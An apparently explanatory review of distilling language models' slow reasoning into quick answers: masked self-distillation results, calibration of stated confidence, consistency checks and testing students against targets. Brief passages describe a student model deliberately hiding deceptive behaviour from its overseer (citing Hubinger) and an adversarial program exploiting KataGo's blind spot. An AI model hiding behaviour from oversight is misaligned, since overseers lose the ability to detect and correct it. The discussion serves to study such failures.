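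A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper reviewed each of the agents' drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and seldom rethought the research. Both gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. More deliberation didn't help much, because the agents couldn't tell which criticisms mattered most.

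Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own favoured approach to the question, knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models, which may do better. Besides the presence of a score, the two studies also differ in that Chen and colleagues' agents worked in teams and shared their findings. Still, the score made 150 attempts worth having, because without one an agent would have to know which of its 150 drafts was best.

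Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this problem to be common in AI safety research. They argue that when tasks are hard to supervise, a person's approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct, and systematic errors can go unnoticed. They suggest that developers either train agents on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skill carries over, or improve the supervision, for instance by splitting hard tasks into easier ones. Amplification is based on splitting tasks this way, and they warn that its conclusion can still be wrong if the results are combined in a flawed way.

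A student model trained on the winning methods from Chen and colleagues' agents would learn from answers that had already passed an outside test. A student trained on papers like those in the other study would learn to support weak conclusions with competent engineering, and you couldn't detect this from its training error.

The critical reviews contained many of the same objections that the human authors raised, so a model may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use its reviews to select what to distil. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A simple test would be to give the reviewer the papers that the human authors wrote on the same two questions and see whether it rates them higher.

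## Which slow reasoning can be compressed into a quick answer?

Even a target that is always correct can be a poor choice for distillation, because a network may be unable to get from the question to the answer without the intermediate steps. People have a similar limit, since practice makes reading effortless but not complex arithmetic. Researchers look for the limit in networks by training a model that reasons well in writing to answer without writing out its reasoning.

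### Hiding the reasoning from the student

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, ran this test on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from 2025. Both have a switch. With thinking on, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and with thinking off it skips that chain. The target and the student can therefore be two copies of one model with the switch in different positions. Training works like this:

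1. With thinking on, the model works through each training problem. Kalwar and colleagues keep only the problems it solves correctly.
2. The target, a copy that never changes, reads the problem and the first part of that reasoning.
3. The student, with thinking off, reads only the problem and writes a response.
4. For each token of the response (a word or piece of a word), the target gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

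Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the reasoning, $m$ its length in tokens and $y$ the student's response. If the target sees a fraction $\alpha$ of the reasoning, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,T(\cdot\mid x,z_{\le \alpha m},y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and the target's probabilities for the next token. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree. It is large when the student favours tokens that the target considers unlikely. Only $T$ depends on $z$, so the student has to match a target that knows more than it does.

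When $\alpha$ is 1, which Kalwar and colleagues call full masking, the target is given all the reasoning and has only the solution left to write, so the student should learn to write the solution straight away. When $\alpha$ is 0.7, the target would continue from 70 per cent of the way through the reasoning, so the student learns to start from there. When $\alpha$ is 0, the target has no extra information, and the student learns to think with the switch off.

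### School mathematics and graph colouring

One group of students trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Another trained on graph colouring, where the model must colour a set of points, some joined by lines, so that no two joined points have the same colour. The training graphs had ten points and 18 lines and needed three or four colours.

Kalwar and colleagues also tested the students on harder problems. MATH-500 and AIME 2025 contain competition mathematics, and the harder graphs had 30 lines and needed six colours. In some graphs the lines were placed at random, and in others a few points had many lines. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

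| Test | Untrained student | Fully masked | 70% masked | Model with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 (258) | 91.4 (302) | 92.9 (1,124) | 94.2 (2,332) |
| MATH-500 | 75.2 (1,051) | 74.1 (763) | 75.9 (3,080) | 76.9 (5,137) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9 (5,552) | 17.8 (1,609) | 44.4 (13,146) | 61.1 (18,190) |
| Familiar graphs | 29.2 (1,576) | 11.5 (67) | 97.5 (3,274) | 91.9 (6,185) |
| Six-colour graphs, random | 13.7 (1,254) | 10.5 (66) | 79.5 (6,906) | 45.4 (15,489) |
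| Six-colour graphs, hubs | 18.4 (1,566) | 10.6 (115) | 88.3 (5,185) | 62.1 (12,134) |

On GSM8K, full masking closed about two-thirds of the gap between the untrained student and the thinking model, and the trained student used about an eighth of the thinking model's tokens. This is weak evidence that the student can do the arithmetic without writing out the steps, because three hundred tokens is enough for a short worked solution like the one the thinking model writes after it finishes thinking. The student probably learned to skip the exploring and rechecking and go straight to that solution.

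The accuracy gain was also limited to the easy problems. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the fully masked student scored slightly lower than before training, though it wrote less.

In graph colouring, the final solution is just a list of points and colours, so a fully masked student has no room to work through the problem. Its accuracy fell to 12 per cent, below the untrained student's 29 per cent. But the untrained student wrote more than 1,500 tokens per graph even with thinking off, so it could still work through the problem in its answer, while the trained student no longer could.

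Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a network can't fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring, but another of their results counts against this. They also trained a student to reproduce only the final answers, without any reasoning, and it coloured 88.7 per cent of familiar graphs correctly in 68 tokens. It can't have memorised them, because there are about 1.7 trillion ways to draw 18 lines between ten numbered points and it trained on at most 10,000 graphs.

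That student also trained for much longer, on about 480,000 examples (with many repeats), while the masked student learned from about 26,000 of its own responses. Kalwar and colleagues report that their masked students had stopped improving, but the 12 per cent may still reflect the training method as much as the task.

The ordinary student did badly on unfamiliar problems. It solved 11.4 per cent of the random six-colour graphs and 26.2 per cent of those with hubs. It solved no GSM8K problems and kept writing until it reached the length limit. The fully masked student solved 87 per cent of GSM8K after the same change of subject.

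### A rule that usually works

A student might do well on familiar graphs by learning a shortcut. The simplest is to take the points in order and give each the lowest-numbered colour that none of its neighbours already has. Kalwar and colleagues print one graph with the answers of the thinking model and five students, ranging from unmasked to fully masked. All six gave the colouring this rule produces.

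The rule involves no search. The model also writes its colours in order, so it can use the colours already in its answer to pick the next one.

But the rule sometimes fails. Suppose four points lie in a line in the order 0, 2, 3, 1, and there are only two colours. The rule gives points 0 and 1 the first colour and point 2 the second. Point 3 then has a neighbour of each colour, so no colour is left for it. The correct solution gives point 1 the second colour, but seeing why requires looking ahead to point 3.

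We can't tell from one printed graph what the students learned in general. But it would be easy to score the rule on all the test graphs and check whether the students fail on the same graphs as the rule.

### Why partial masking beat the thinking model

The 70 per cent masked student did better than the thinking model on all three sets of graphs, using about half the tokens. Kalwar and colleagues credit this to training on the student's own attempts at this kind of problem. But the unmasked student was trained in the same way and scored only about the same as the thinking model on the familiar graphs (92.3 per cent) and the random six-colour ones (46.7 per cent), so the masking must have helped.

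The filter in the first step may explain how, because it meant that all the reasoning shown to the target led to a correct answer. A target that has read 70 per cent of that reasoning is probably a better guide than the same model reasoning from scratch. If so, the student was copying a better process than the one in the table's last column.

It is less clear whether the student does the missing 70 per cent of the work internally. Kalwar and colleagues point out that the partly masked students start mid-thought. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged that 94 to 100 per cent of their responses began abruptly, compared with none of the thinking model's. But a model can start in the middle without having done any of the earlier work.

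On the printed graph, the 30 per cent masked student first confuses which points are joined, then starts again from point 0. The 50 per cent student lists the right colours for five points, loses track and also starts again. The 70 per cent student immediately names colours for eight of the ten points, and seven match its final answer. This looks like compressed reasoning, although the simple rule could also have produced those colours.

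### Thinking with the switch off

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar method on competition mathematics. The target could read a reference solution to each problem and could also think. The study varied these separately to see which helped the student. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three competitions.

| Target used in training | Student's thinking off | Student's thinking on |
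|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinks, sees the solution | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinks, sees no solution | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Thinks, sees the solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Doesn't think, sees the solution | 19.5% | 64.6% |

With thinking off, the student improved only when the target had thinking on, and a relevant solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. The student had mostly learned to think even with thinking off, so the improvement didn't come from compression. Across the Qwen3 models, students of thinking targets wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, and up to 70 per cent of their responses included the marker that ends a stretch of thinking. With thinking on, the student improved by only about two points.

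The unmasked students in the other experiment did much the same. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 18.9 to 46.7 per cent, and its responses grew from about 5,600 tokens to 12,600. In both experiments, the student learned to write whatever the target had left to write. Accuracy with thinking off therefore measures compression only if one also checks response length.

The responses were much shorter in *NaturalThoughts* by Li, Emad and colleagues (2025). They used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the target and trained one student on its full reasoning and another on its final answers alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the first student scored 37.6 per cent with about 8,700 tokens per question. The second scored 34.0 per cent with about 320. Its responses were 27 times shorter, and it lost only 3.6 percentage points. (The text of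 the paper gives the loss as 4.6 per cent, which doesn't match its own table.)

This trade-off may be less favourable than it seems. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and neither student scored far above that. Perhaps the loss in accuracy was small because the student trained on the full reasoning hadn't yet learned much of it. With 500,000 training examples, such a student reached about 48 per cent, but Li and colleagues don't report a score for a student trained only on answers with that many examples.

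The student trained on answers also lost the ability to reason at length. When Li and colleagues told it to think carefully, it wrote only 541 tokens and scored 32.4 per cent. They then trained a third student on full reasoning for hard questions (those on which two models disagreed) and on answers alone for the rest. This student could respond with or without reasoning, and it scored 38.9 per cent with thinking turned on, although only 36 per cent of its training examples contained reasoning.

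### How many steps fit into one pass

A likely reason why some reasoning resists compression is that a network can do only so many things in sequence before it has to write something down. A network with $L$ layers passes its input through them in order, and each layer works on the results of the one below. The first token of an answer therefore gets $L$ layers of processing, however hard the question is. Each token the network writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so if it writes $n$ tokens of working first, the longest possible chain of dependent operations is

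$$L(n+1).$$

A 24-layer network that answers immediately runs 24 layer computations in sequence. If it writes 75 tokens of working first, the sequence can be as long as $24 \times 76 = 1{,}824$.

The written reasoning could therefore help even when its content is wrong. Kalwar and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's answer can be right when its reasoning is wrong, and they ask whether the model needs to write the reasoning at all. It may still need to, because writing gives it extra passes.

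*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have networks answer without writing out their working, which took about 75 tokens when they multiplied two five-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues first trained a network to write out the working and recorded its internal states as it did so. They then trained a second network to predict a selection of those states directly from the question. A third network used the predicted states to give the answer. The table shows accuracy for different versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

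| Training | Layers | Four-digit multiplication | Five-digit multiplication | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 12 | 29% | 1% | 13% |
| Answers only | 24 | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| Answers only | 36 | 34% | 1% | 13% |
| Predicted states | 12 | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicted states | 24 | 96% | 96% | 22% |
| Written working | 24 | 100% | 100% | 44% |

With predicted states, the 12-layer networks could do four-digit multiplication but not five-digit, while the 24-layer networks could do both. Deng and colleagues suggest that a network needs enough layers for the steps of the calculation. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the 24-layer networks also had more capacity in each layer.

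The table also shows that a failure to compress reasoning doesn't prove that it can't be compressed. A 36-layer network trained only on answers got 34 per cent of four-digit products right, while two 12-layer networks working together got 97 per cent. The 36-layer network had enough layers, but its training didn't lead it to a working method.

People almost never learn to do such multiplication at a glance, so reasoning that is hard for people to compress may be easy for a network, and perhaps vice versa. Deng and colleagues described their aim as turning System 2 reasoning into System 1, but Li and colleagues credit the idea to *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, which Yu and colleagues published a year later.

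Chess is another example of what a network can do without writing anything down. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026), a company's report on a model built for quick judgments, cites 2024 work by Ruoss and colleagues in which networks played at grandmaster level without search. This fits Simon's view that much of a master's skill is recognition. But a playing level is an average over many positions, so a network could reach a high level by judging ordinary positions very well and still miss a win that depends on ten exact moves.

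### What the step count proves

Because of how it is built, a network can't carry out a method in a single pass if the method has more sequential steps than its layers can carry out. It may still be able to solve the problem in one pass if another method needs fewer sequential steps.

Working in parallel can greatly reduce the number of sequential steps a task needs. In Christiano and colleagues' shuffle task, each of 64 items points to another, and following 63 pointers one at a time takes 63 sequential steps. But one can also work out where two steps lead from every item at once, then use those results to find where four steps lead, then eight, 16 and 32. Since 63 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, combining these jumps gives the answer in six rounds. This takes more than 300 lookups instead of 63, but a network can do many lookups in parallel within one layer.

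Computer scientists widely believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently have no shortcut to a quick answer, but nobody has proved it. So counting the steps in a piece of slow reasoning usually isn't enough to show that it can't be compressed. Even when a shorter method exists, training may not find it.

Ten points and four colours allow only about a million colourings, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all. Graph colouring belongs to a class of hard problems called NP-complete, but that classification concerns how the work grows as graphs get larger, so it doesn't explain the 12 per cent on graphs this small.

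### Measuring the gap

A developer has to test whether a student has compressed its target's reasoning, and one average score isn't enough because it can hide a large loss on hard questions. The fully masked Qwen3-4B is 2.8 points less accurate than the thinking model on GSM8K and 43.3 points less accurate on AIME 2025. If 90 per cent of users' questions resembled GSM8K and 10 per cent resembled AIME 2025, the average loss would be about 6.9 points, and nearly two-thirds of it would come from the hardest tenth of the questions.

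The test also needs kinds of questions the student hasn't trained on. The student that coloured 88.7 per cent of familiar graphs would have looked excellent if it hadn't also been tested on six-colour graphs. Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar weakness in programming, using a method that trains a model to match a target that is given a successful attempt at each problem. The method's inventors had trained and tested models on the same problems, changing only the automatic checks. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half of the problems out of training. After training with the method, Qwen3-8B scored 23 points higher on the problems it had trained on but 2.5 points lower on the new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for passing the checks, raised its score on the new problems by 3.7 points.

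Detecting a small gap between two models' scores takes many questions. A developer would need about 1,300 questions for each model to tell 91.4 from 94.2 per cent with reasonable reliability, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, which is enough to detect a 43-point gap but not a 5-point gap.

When there is a gap, the developer can let the student write more and see whether the gap closes. If it does, the student probably needed more space to work through the steps. If accuracy stays low however much the student writes, the student more likely lacks knowledge or a sound method, and the developer should change the training.

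The developer could use the student where the gap is small and the thinking model elsewhere. With the mix of questions above, the thinking model would write an average of about 3,900 tokens per question. If it handled only the hard tenth and the student handled the rest, the average would fall to about 2,100 tokens, and accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points. The saving is less than half because the hard questions account for so many of the tokens. The developer would also have to identify the hard questions in advance, perhaps by checking whether two cheaper models disagree, as Li and colleagues did to choose training examples.

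## How can a quick answer be checked when the truth is not at hand?

Quick answers are most tempting when the truth is slow or expensive to find, which also makes it hard to check them directly. A user can still ask the model how confident it is, rephrase the question, run some questions through the slow process the model learned to copy, or look for signs that a question is unlike those in its training. Each check catches some errors, but all of them can miss a mistake that the model shares with the slow process.

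### Stated confidence

Language models are usually too confident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with the main analyses fixed in advance. On average, the models rated their answers 88 per cent likely to be right, but 79 per cent were.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. One set of questions gave a person's sex and minimum age and asked for a guess at the age of death, along with the probability that the guess would be right to within a certain number of years. American life tables give the true probability, so Michael and colleagues could measure calibration without waiting for outcomes. As the allowed error shrank, the models' confidence fell,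 but by less than the true probability did. For guesses within 20 years, the models gave an 81 per cent chance of being right when the true chance was 92 per cent. For guesses within one year, they gave a 34 per cent chance when the true chance was 10 per cent.

This makes it risky to correct a model's confidence with a simple adjustment. A developer who tested the model only on easy questions would find it underconfident and raise its confidence, which would make it more overconfident on hard questions.

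More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some questions need careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others ask for the fifth word of a chapter in a well-known novel, or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses every time and states 25 per cent confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

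The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7 per cent of the questions right, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5 per cent right, and would have scored 0.208 by doing the same. Knowing which answers to doubt therefore halved the volunteer's score but cut the model's by little more than a quarter. The volunteer is only one person, and could presumably see whether a web search had turned up the answer. But the comparison suggests that the best models in the test owed their scores more to accuracy than to knowing which answers to doubt.

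Reasoning before answering seems to help models tell when they are wrong. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, though part of that gain may come from greater accuracy. On the life-table questions, the reasoning models' average confidence was within a point of their true chances of being right, while the ordinary chat models' was about 14 points too high. Neither study involved distillation, and the chat models differed from the reasoning models in other ways. Still, a student that learns to skip its target's reasoning may lose some ability to tell when it is wrong.

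Training can also damage calibration directly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1 points. The paper cites research by Leng and colleagues, which found that the reward models used in training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, so poor calibration may be another result of learning from approval.

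The same models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed identical answers either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Depending on how they asked, confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's reply. A model therefore rates its own work too generously, and presenting the work as someone else's is an easy way to get a less biased estimate.

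### Calibrated to the target

A student has a further problem, because its training gives it reason to be confident about what the target would say, which isn't the same as being confident about the truth. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. The student gives its answer a probability $q$ of matching the target's, and it is perfectly calibrated in this sense. The target is right with probability $a$, whether or not the student predicts it correctly. The chance that the student's answer is true is then

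$$q\,a + (1-q)(1-a).$$

If $q$ is 0.95 and $a$ is 0.70, the student is right 68 per cent of the time. A user who reads "95 per cent" as the chance that the answer is true will be badly misled, even though the student has learned exactly what it was trained to do.

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026), the target, a model with seven billion parameters, averaged 74.5 per cent confidence on five-option algebra problems but got 44.7 per cent right. A much smaller student trained on the target's probabilities averaged 48 per cent confidence and got 26.6 per cent right, so it kept much of the target's overconfidence.

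Brown and Russell then replaced the target's stated probabilities with those of a probe, a small network that predicts the right answer from the target's internal activity. The probe was 52 per cent confident and 50.3 per cent accurate. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5 per cent confident and 29.4 per cent accurate, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6. However, the probe had learned from the correct answers, so a developer who has none can't copy this remedy exactly. Both students were barely better than guessing, which would score 20 per cent, so the experiment is better evidence about how overconfidence spreads than about how to build a useful student.

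A student's calibration also depends on the form of its training data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured calibration to the target and to the truth separately, and found that students trained only on the target's top answer were not calibrated to the truth. A single answer doesn't show whether the target was nearly certain or nearly undecided. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports a related result for small, old models, in which students that saw one sampled answer per question varied less in their answers than the target did.

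*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the literature on agents, models that act over many steps, and finds it largely untested whether calibration carries over to smaller students. It gives one reason to doubt that it does. A student makes different mistakes from its target and so ends up in different situations, including some that the target could handle and the student can't. A confidence estimator fitted to the target will be too optimistic in those situations.

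Student models are usually small, and small models may be the worst at stating confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when assistants with three to nine billion parameters are simply asked for a percentage, they state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

### How this differs from a person's confidence

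People's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, too. Kahneman and Klein accept the saying that true experts "know when they don't know", but add that nonexperts don't, whether or not they think they are experts. So a listener would have to establish that someone is an expert before relying on that person's doubts.

A network differs from a human expert in that researchers can look inside it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is correct, but that the confidence they state barely reflects it. The signal and the stated confidence correspond to directions in the network's internal activity that are nearly at right angles (their cosine is below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The stated confidence became much better calibrated when researchers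 adjusted it to match the signal.

Nobody can do this for a nurse. We can also ask a network ten thousand questions and use the results to correct its confidence, which would take years with a human expert. But both remedies require questions with known answers. If those answers come from the target, the correction will only make the student's confidence better at predicting whether it agrees with the target.

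### Consistency

A judge who gives different answers to the same question must be wrong at least some of the time, and we can detect this without knowing the right answer. Weiss and Shanteau based a measure of expertise on this idea in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003). The measure is a ratio called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. They included the statistician William Cochran in the name because he had suggested a similar ratio for comparing measuring instruments.

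A good judge should give different answers to different cases and the same answer to the same case. The index divides the first kind of variation by the second. Suppose a judge rates $n$ cases $r$ times each, $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th rating of case $i$, $m_i$ is the average rating of that case, and $m$ is the average of all the ratings. Then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{r\sum_i (m_i - m)^2/(n-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij}-m_i)^2/\big(n(r-1)\big)}.$$

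The numerator measures how much a person's ratings differ between cases, and the denominator measures how much they differ when the same case is repeated. Someone who writes down random numbers will score about 1. In the table below, four doctors rate the risk to the same four patients from 0 to 100, and each rates every patient twice without recognising the repeats.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Index |
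|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 15, 25 | 35, 45 | 55, 65 | 75, 85 | 26.7 |
| Doctor B | 40, 50 | 45, 55 | 50, 60 | 55, 65 | 1.7 |
| Doctor C | 30, 40 | 50, 60 | 70, 80 | 90, 100 | 26.7 |
| Doctor D | 85, 75 | 65, 55 | 45, 35 | 25, 15 | 26.7 |

All four doctors change their ratings by ten points the second time. For Doctor A, the numerator is 1,333 and the denominator is 50. Doctor B is just as steady but hardly tells the patients apart, so the numerator is only 83.

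Doctor C gives Doctor A's ratings plus 15, and Doctor D ranks the patients in the opposite order. Both score as well as Doctor A, although at least two of the three must be wrong about the risks. A doctor who rated patients by their height would also score very well. Weiss and Shanteau accept this. They regard discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so the index can be used to identify bad judges but not to confirm that a judge is good.

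The index needs adapting for a network. At a temperature of zero, a network normally gives the same answer every time, so the denominator is zero and the index is infinite. A tester therefore has to change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options or the patient's name.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) extended this idea to logic in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They looked for answers that couldn't all be right, in tasks where people can't easily judge any single answer. Most strikingly, a chess program that plays better than any person sometimes gave opposite verdicts on who was winning in two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse, which is impossible. Another model, acting as a judge, granted bail to a defendant only after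 the researchers had added a crime to his criminal record.

Forecasts are well suited to such tests because they can be checked for contradictions before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much money someone could make by betting against a model's contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell a bet on each party for 60 cents, promising to pay \$1 if that party wins. The gambler collects \$1.20 and pays out at most \$1. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

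That correlation makes consistency useful for choosing between forecasters, but it doesn't show that the most consistent one is accurate. Suppose a model gives a war a 30 per cent chance of starting within a year and a 45 per cent chance within two, and gives peace the remaining 70 and 55 per cent. Nobody could guarantee a profit by betting against these numbers, but they would be badly wrong if the true chances of war were 10 and 18 per cent. A steady bias passes both the repetition test and the logical one, and distillation readily produces steady biases because the student consistently applies whatever it learned from its target.

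### Asking the slow process again

Comparing the student with its target is more direct. A developer can draw questions at random from those that users ask, put each one to the slow process, and count the disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is $d$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ questions is $(1-d)^n$. The highest rate that would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing no disagreements is

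$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer who finds no disagreements in 300 questions can be 95 per cent confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 1 per cent. A single disagreement would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If the target costs \$10 a question, the test costs \$3,000, which is not much for a student that will answer millions of questions.

The limit applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. Suppose one question in 500 concerns a rare disease, and the student gets all of these wrong. A sample of 300 has a 55 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the test would not reveal the problem. If the student is later used in a specialist hospital where a fifth of the questions concern that disease, it will disagree with its target a fifth of the time. A developer who cares about rare diseases should test them separately, with a sample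 of 300 questions about them.

The target may also give different answers to the same question. If a panel of models changes its answer on 8 per cent of questions when asked a second time, a student that differs from the panel on 8 per cent may be copying it as well as any student could. The developer should therefore run the target twice on part of the sample to measure how often its answers change. Where the student and the target differ, the target may be wrong, since most of the statistical models built to copy Goldberg's clinicians were more accurate than the clinicians.

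Comparing the student's answers with the target's doesn't reveal errors they share. When each answer is either right or wrong, the student's accuracy can differ from the target's by at most the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 1 per cent of questions and the target is right 90 per cent of the time, the student is right between 89 and 91 per cent of the time. If the target is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same rate of disagreement puts the student between 39 and 41 per cent. The comparison can therefore show that the student is about as accurate as the target, but someone has to measure the target's accuracy separately.

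Random sampling is also inefficient for finding rare but serious failures. Hubinger describes a version of iterated amplification that searches for them. Each time the target changes, a person working with the earlier model looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour in the student, using tools for inspecting its internals and questions designed to make it fail. He warns that a student deliberately hiding something might still go undetected, even by a more capable overseer.

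### Agreement with experts

When a model is trained to copy a group of human experts, developers often test it by how well it agrees with them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* for a product of their company, Forum AI. They interviewed experts about how they assess AI models' answers to news questions, wrote the experts' reasoning down as a set of standards, and built an automated judge to apply those standards.

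Two further experts applied the standards independently. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral. After a senior expert had settled the disagreements, the automated judge was compared with the experts' labels. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.81 for the type of source and 0.86 for neutrality, where 1 would be perfect. It did less well on whole answers, where its scores for the overall quality of the sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

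Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise ways of rating sources without the experts' help, and the resulting ratings agreed with the experts' much less. This shows that the written standards carry information about what the experts think, but not that the experts are right, because success was measured against the experts' own labels. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and that a different panel might have produced a different standard.

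The paper cites Kahneman and Klein to justify relying on experts, and names intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may meet their conditions for trusting intuition. But Shanteau, whom it cites next, listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly. Neutrality is even harder to learn to judge, because a doctor may eventually find out that a diagnosis was wrong, but no later event shows an editor that an article was biased. Editors do get feedback from colleagues and readers, but they could learn from it to agree with one another whether or not they are right.

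Expert agreement may be enough to establish neutrality, since one could argue that neutrality is simply whatever fair-minded experts of different political views would accept. That argument doesn't work for a medical diagnosis or a forecast. The company hopes to extend its method to healthcare, defence and finance, where it would have to compare some of its judge's verdicts with what actually happened.

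### Unfamiliar cases

Human experts are also safer because they sometimes notice when a case is strange. Kahneman and Klein mention physicians who realise that a patient's illness fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. If a student model could reliably notice strange cases, it could hand over exactly the questions that need slow reasoning.

Kahneman and Klein say chess is one of the few activities in which a master won't meet a genuinely new challenge. Go looks like another. Its rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and the best programs have played millions of games against themselves, which gives them far more practice and feedback than any human expert has had.

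Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), found a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games. They trained a second program solely to win against a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program played Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it. In Go, players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second program lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, which is an unusual shape, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

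People could learn the trick too. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who had worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other leading programs that had never faced the attacker in training.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined the results in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tested three repairs, each against an attacker newly trained to defeat it:

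- The developers' own version, trained on examples of the attack, lost 91 per cent of games.
- A version that went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining lost 81 per cent.
- A program with a different kind of network, the transformer design used in language models, lost 78 per cent.

The repairs partly protected the programs against known attacks. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples but not the general danger. These results are from 2024 and don't cover programs trained since.

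The most likely explanation is that the training games lacked the relevant cases, just as an employer never sees how the applicants she rejected would have performed. A program that trains by playing itself meets only the positions its own moves lead to. If neither side can exploit a ring, the ring never causes a loss, so the program doesn't learn that it is dangerous, even if the feedback on every game is exact.

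KataGo searches ahead before it moves, but this slower process had the same weakness. More searching made the attack less successful but did not stop it. A developer who compared the network's quick judgments with the search on randomly chosen games would have found very little wrong, because the positions that exposed the weakness were rare and the search often misjudged them too. Average performance would not have revealed the weakness either, since the program was better than any human in ordinary play.

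A hostile opponent searched for these positions, so they are less worrying for a system that only gets ordinary questions from people who want correct answers. But rare situations also arise by accident, and people who stand to gain will search for weaknesses in a model that approves loans or screens job applications.

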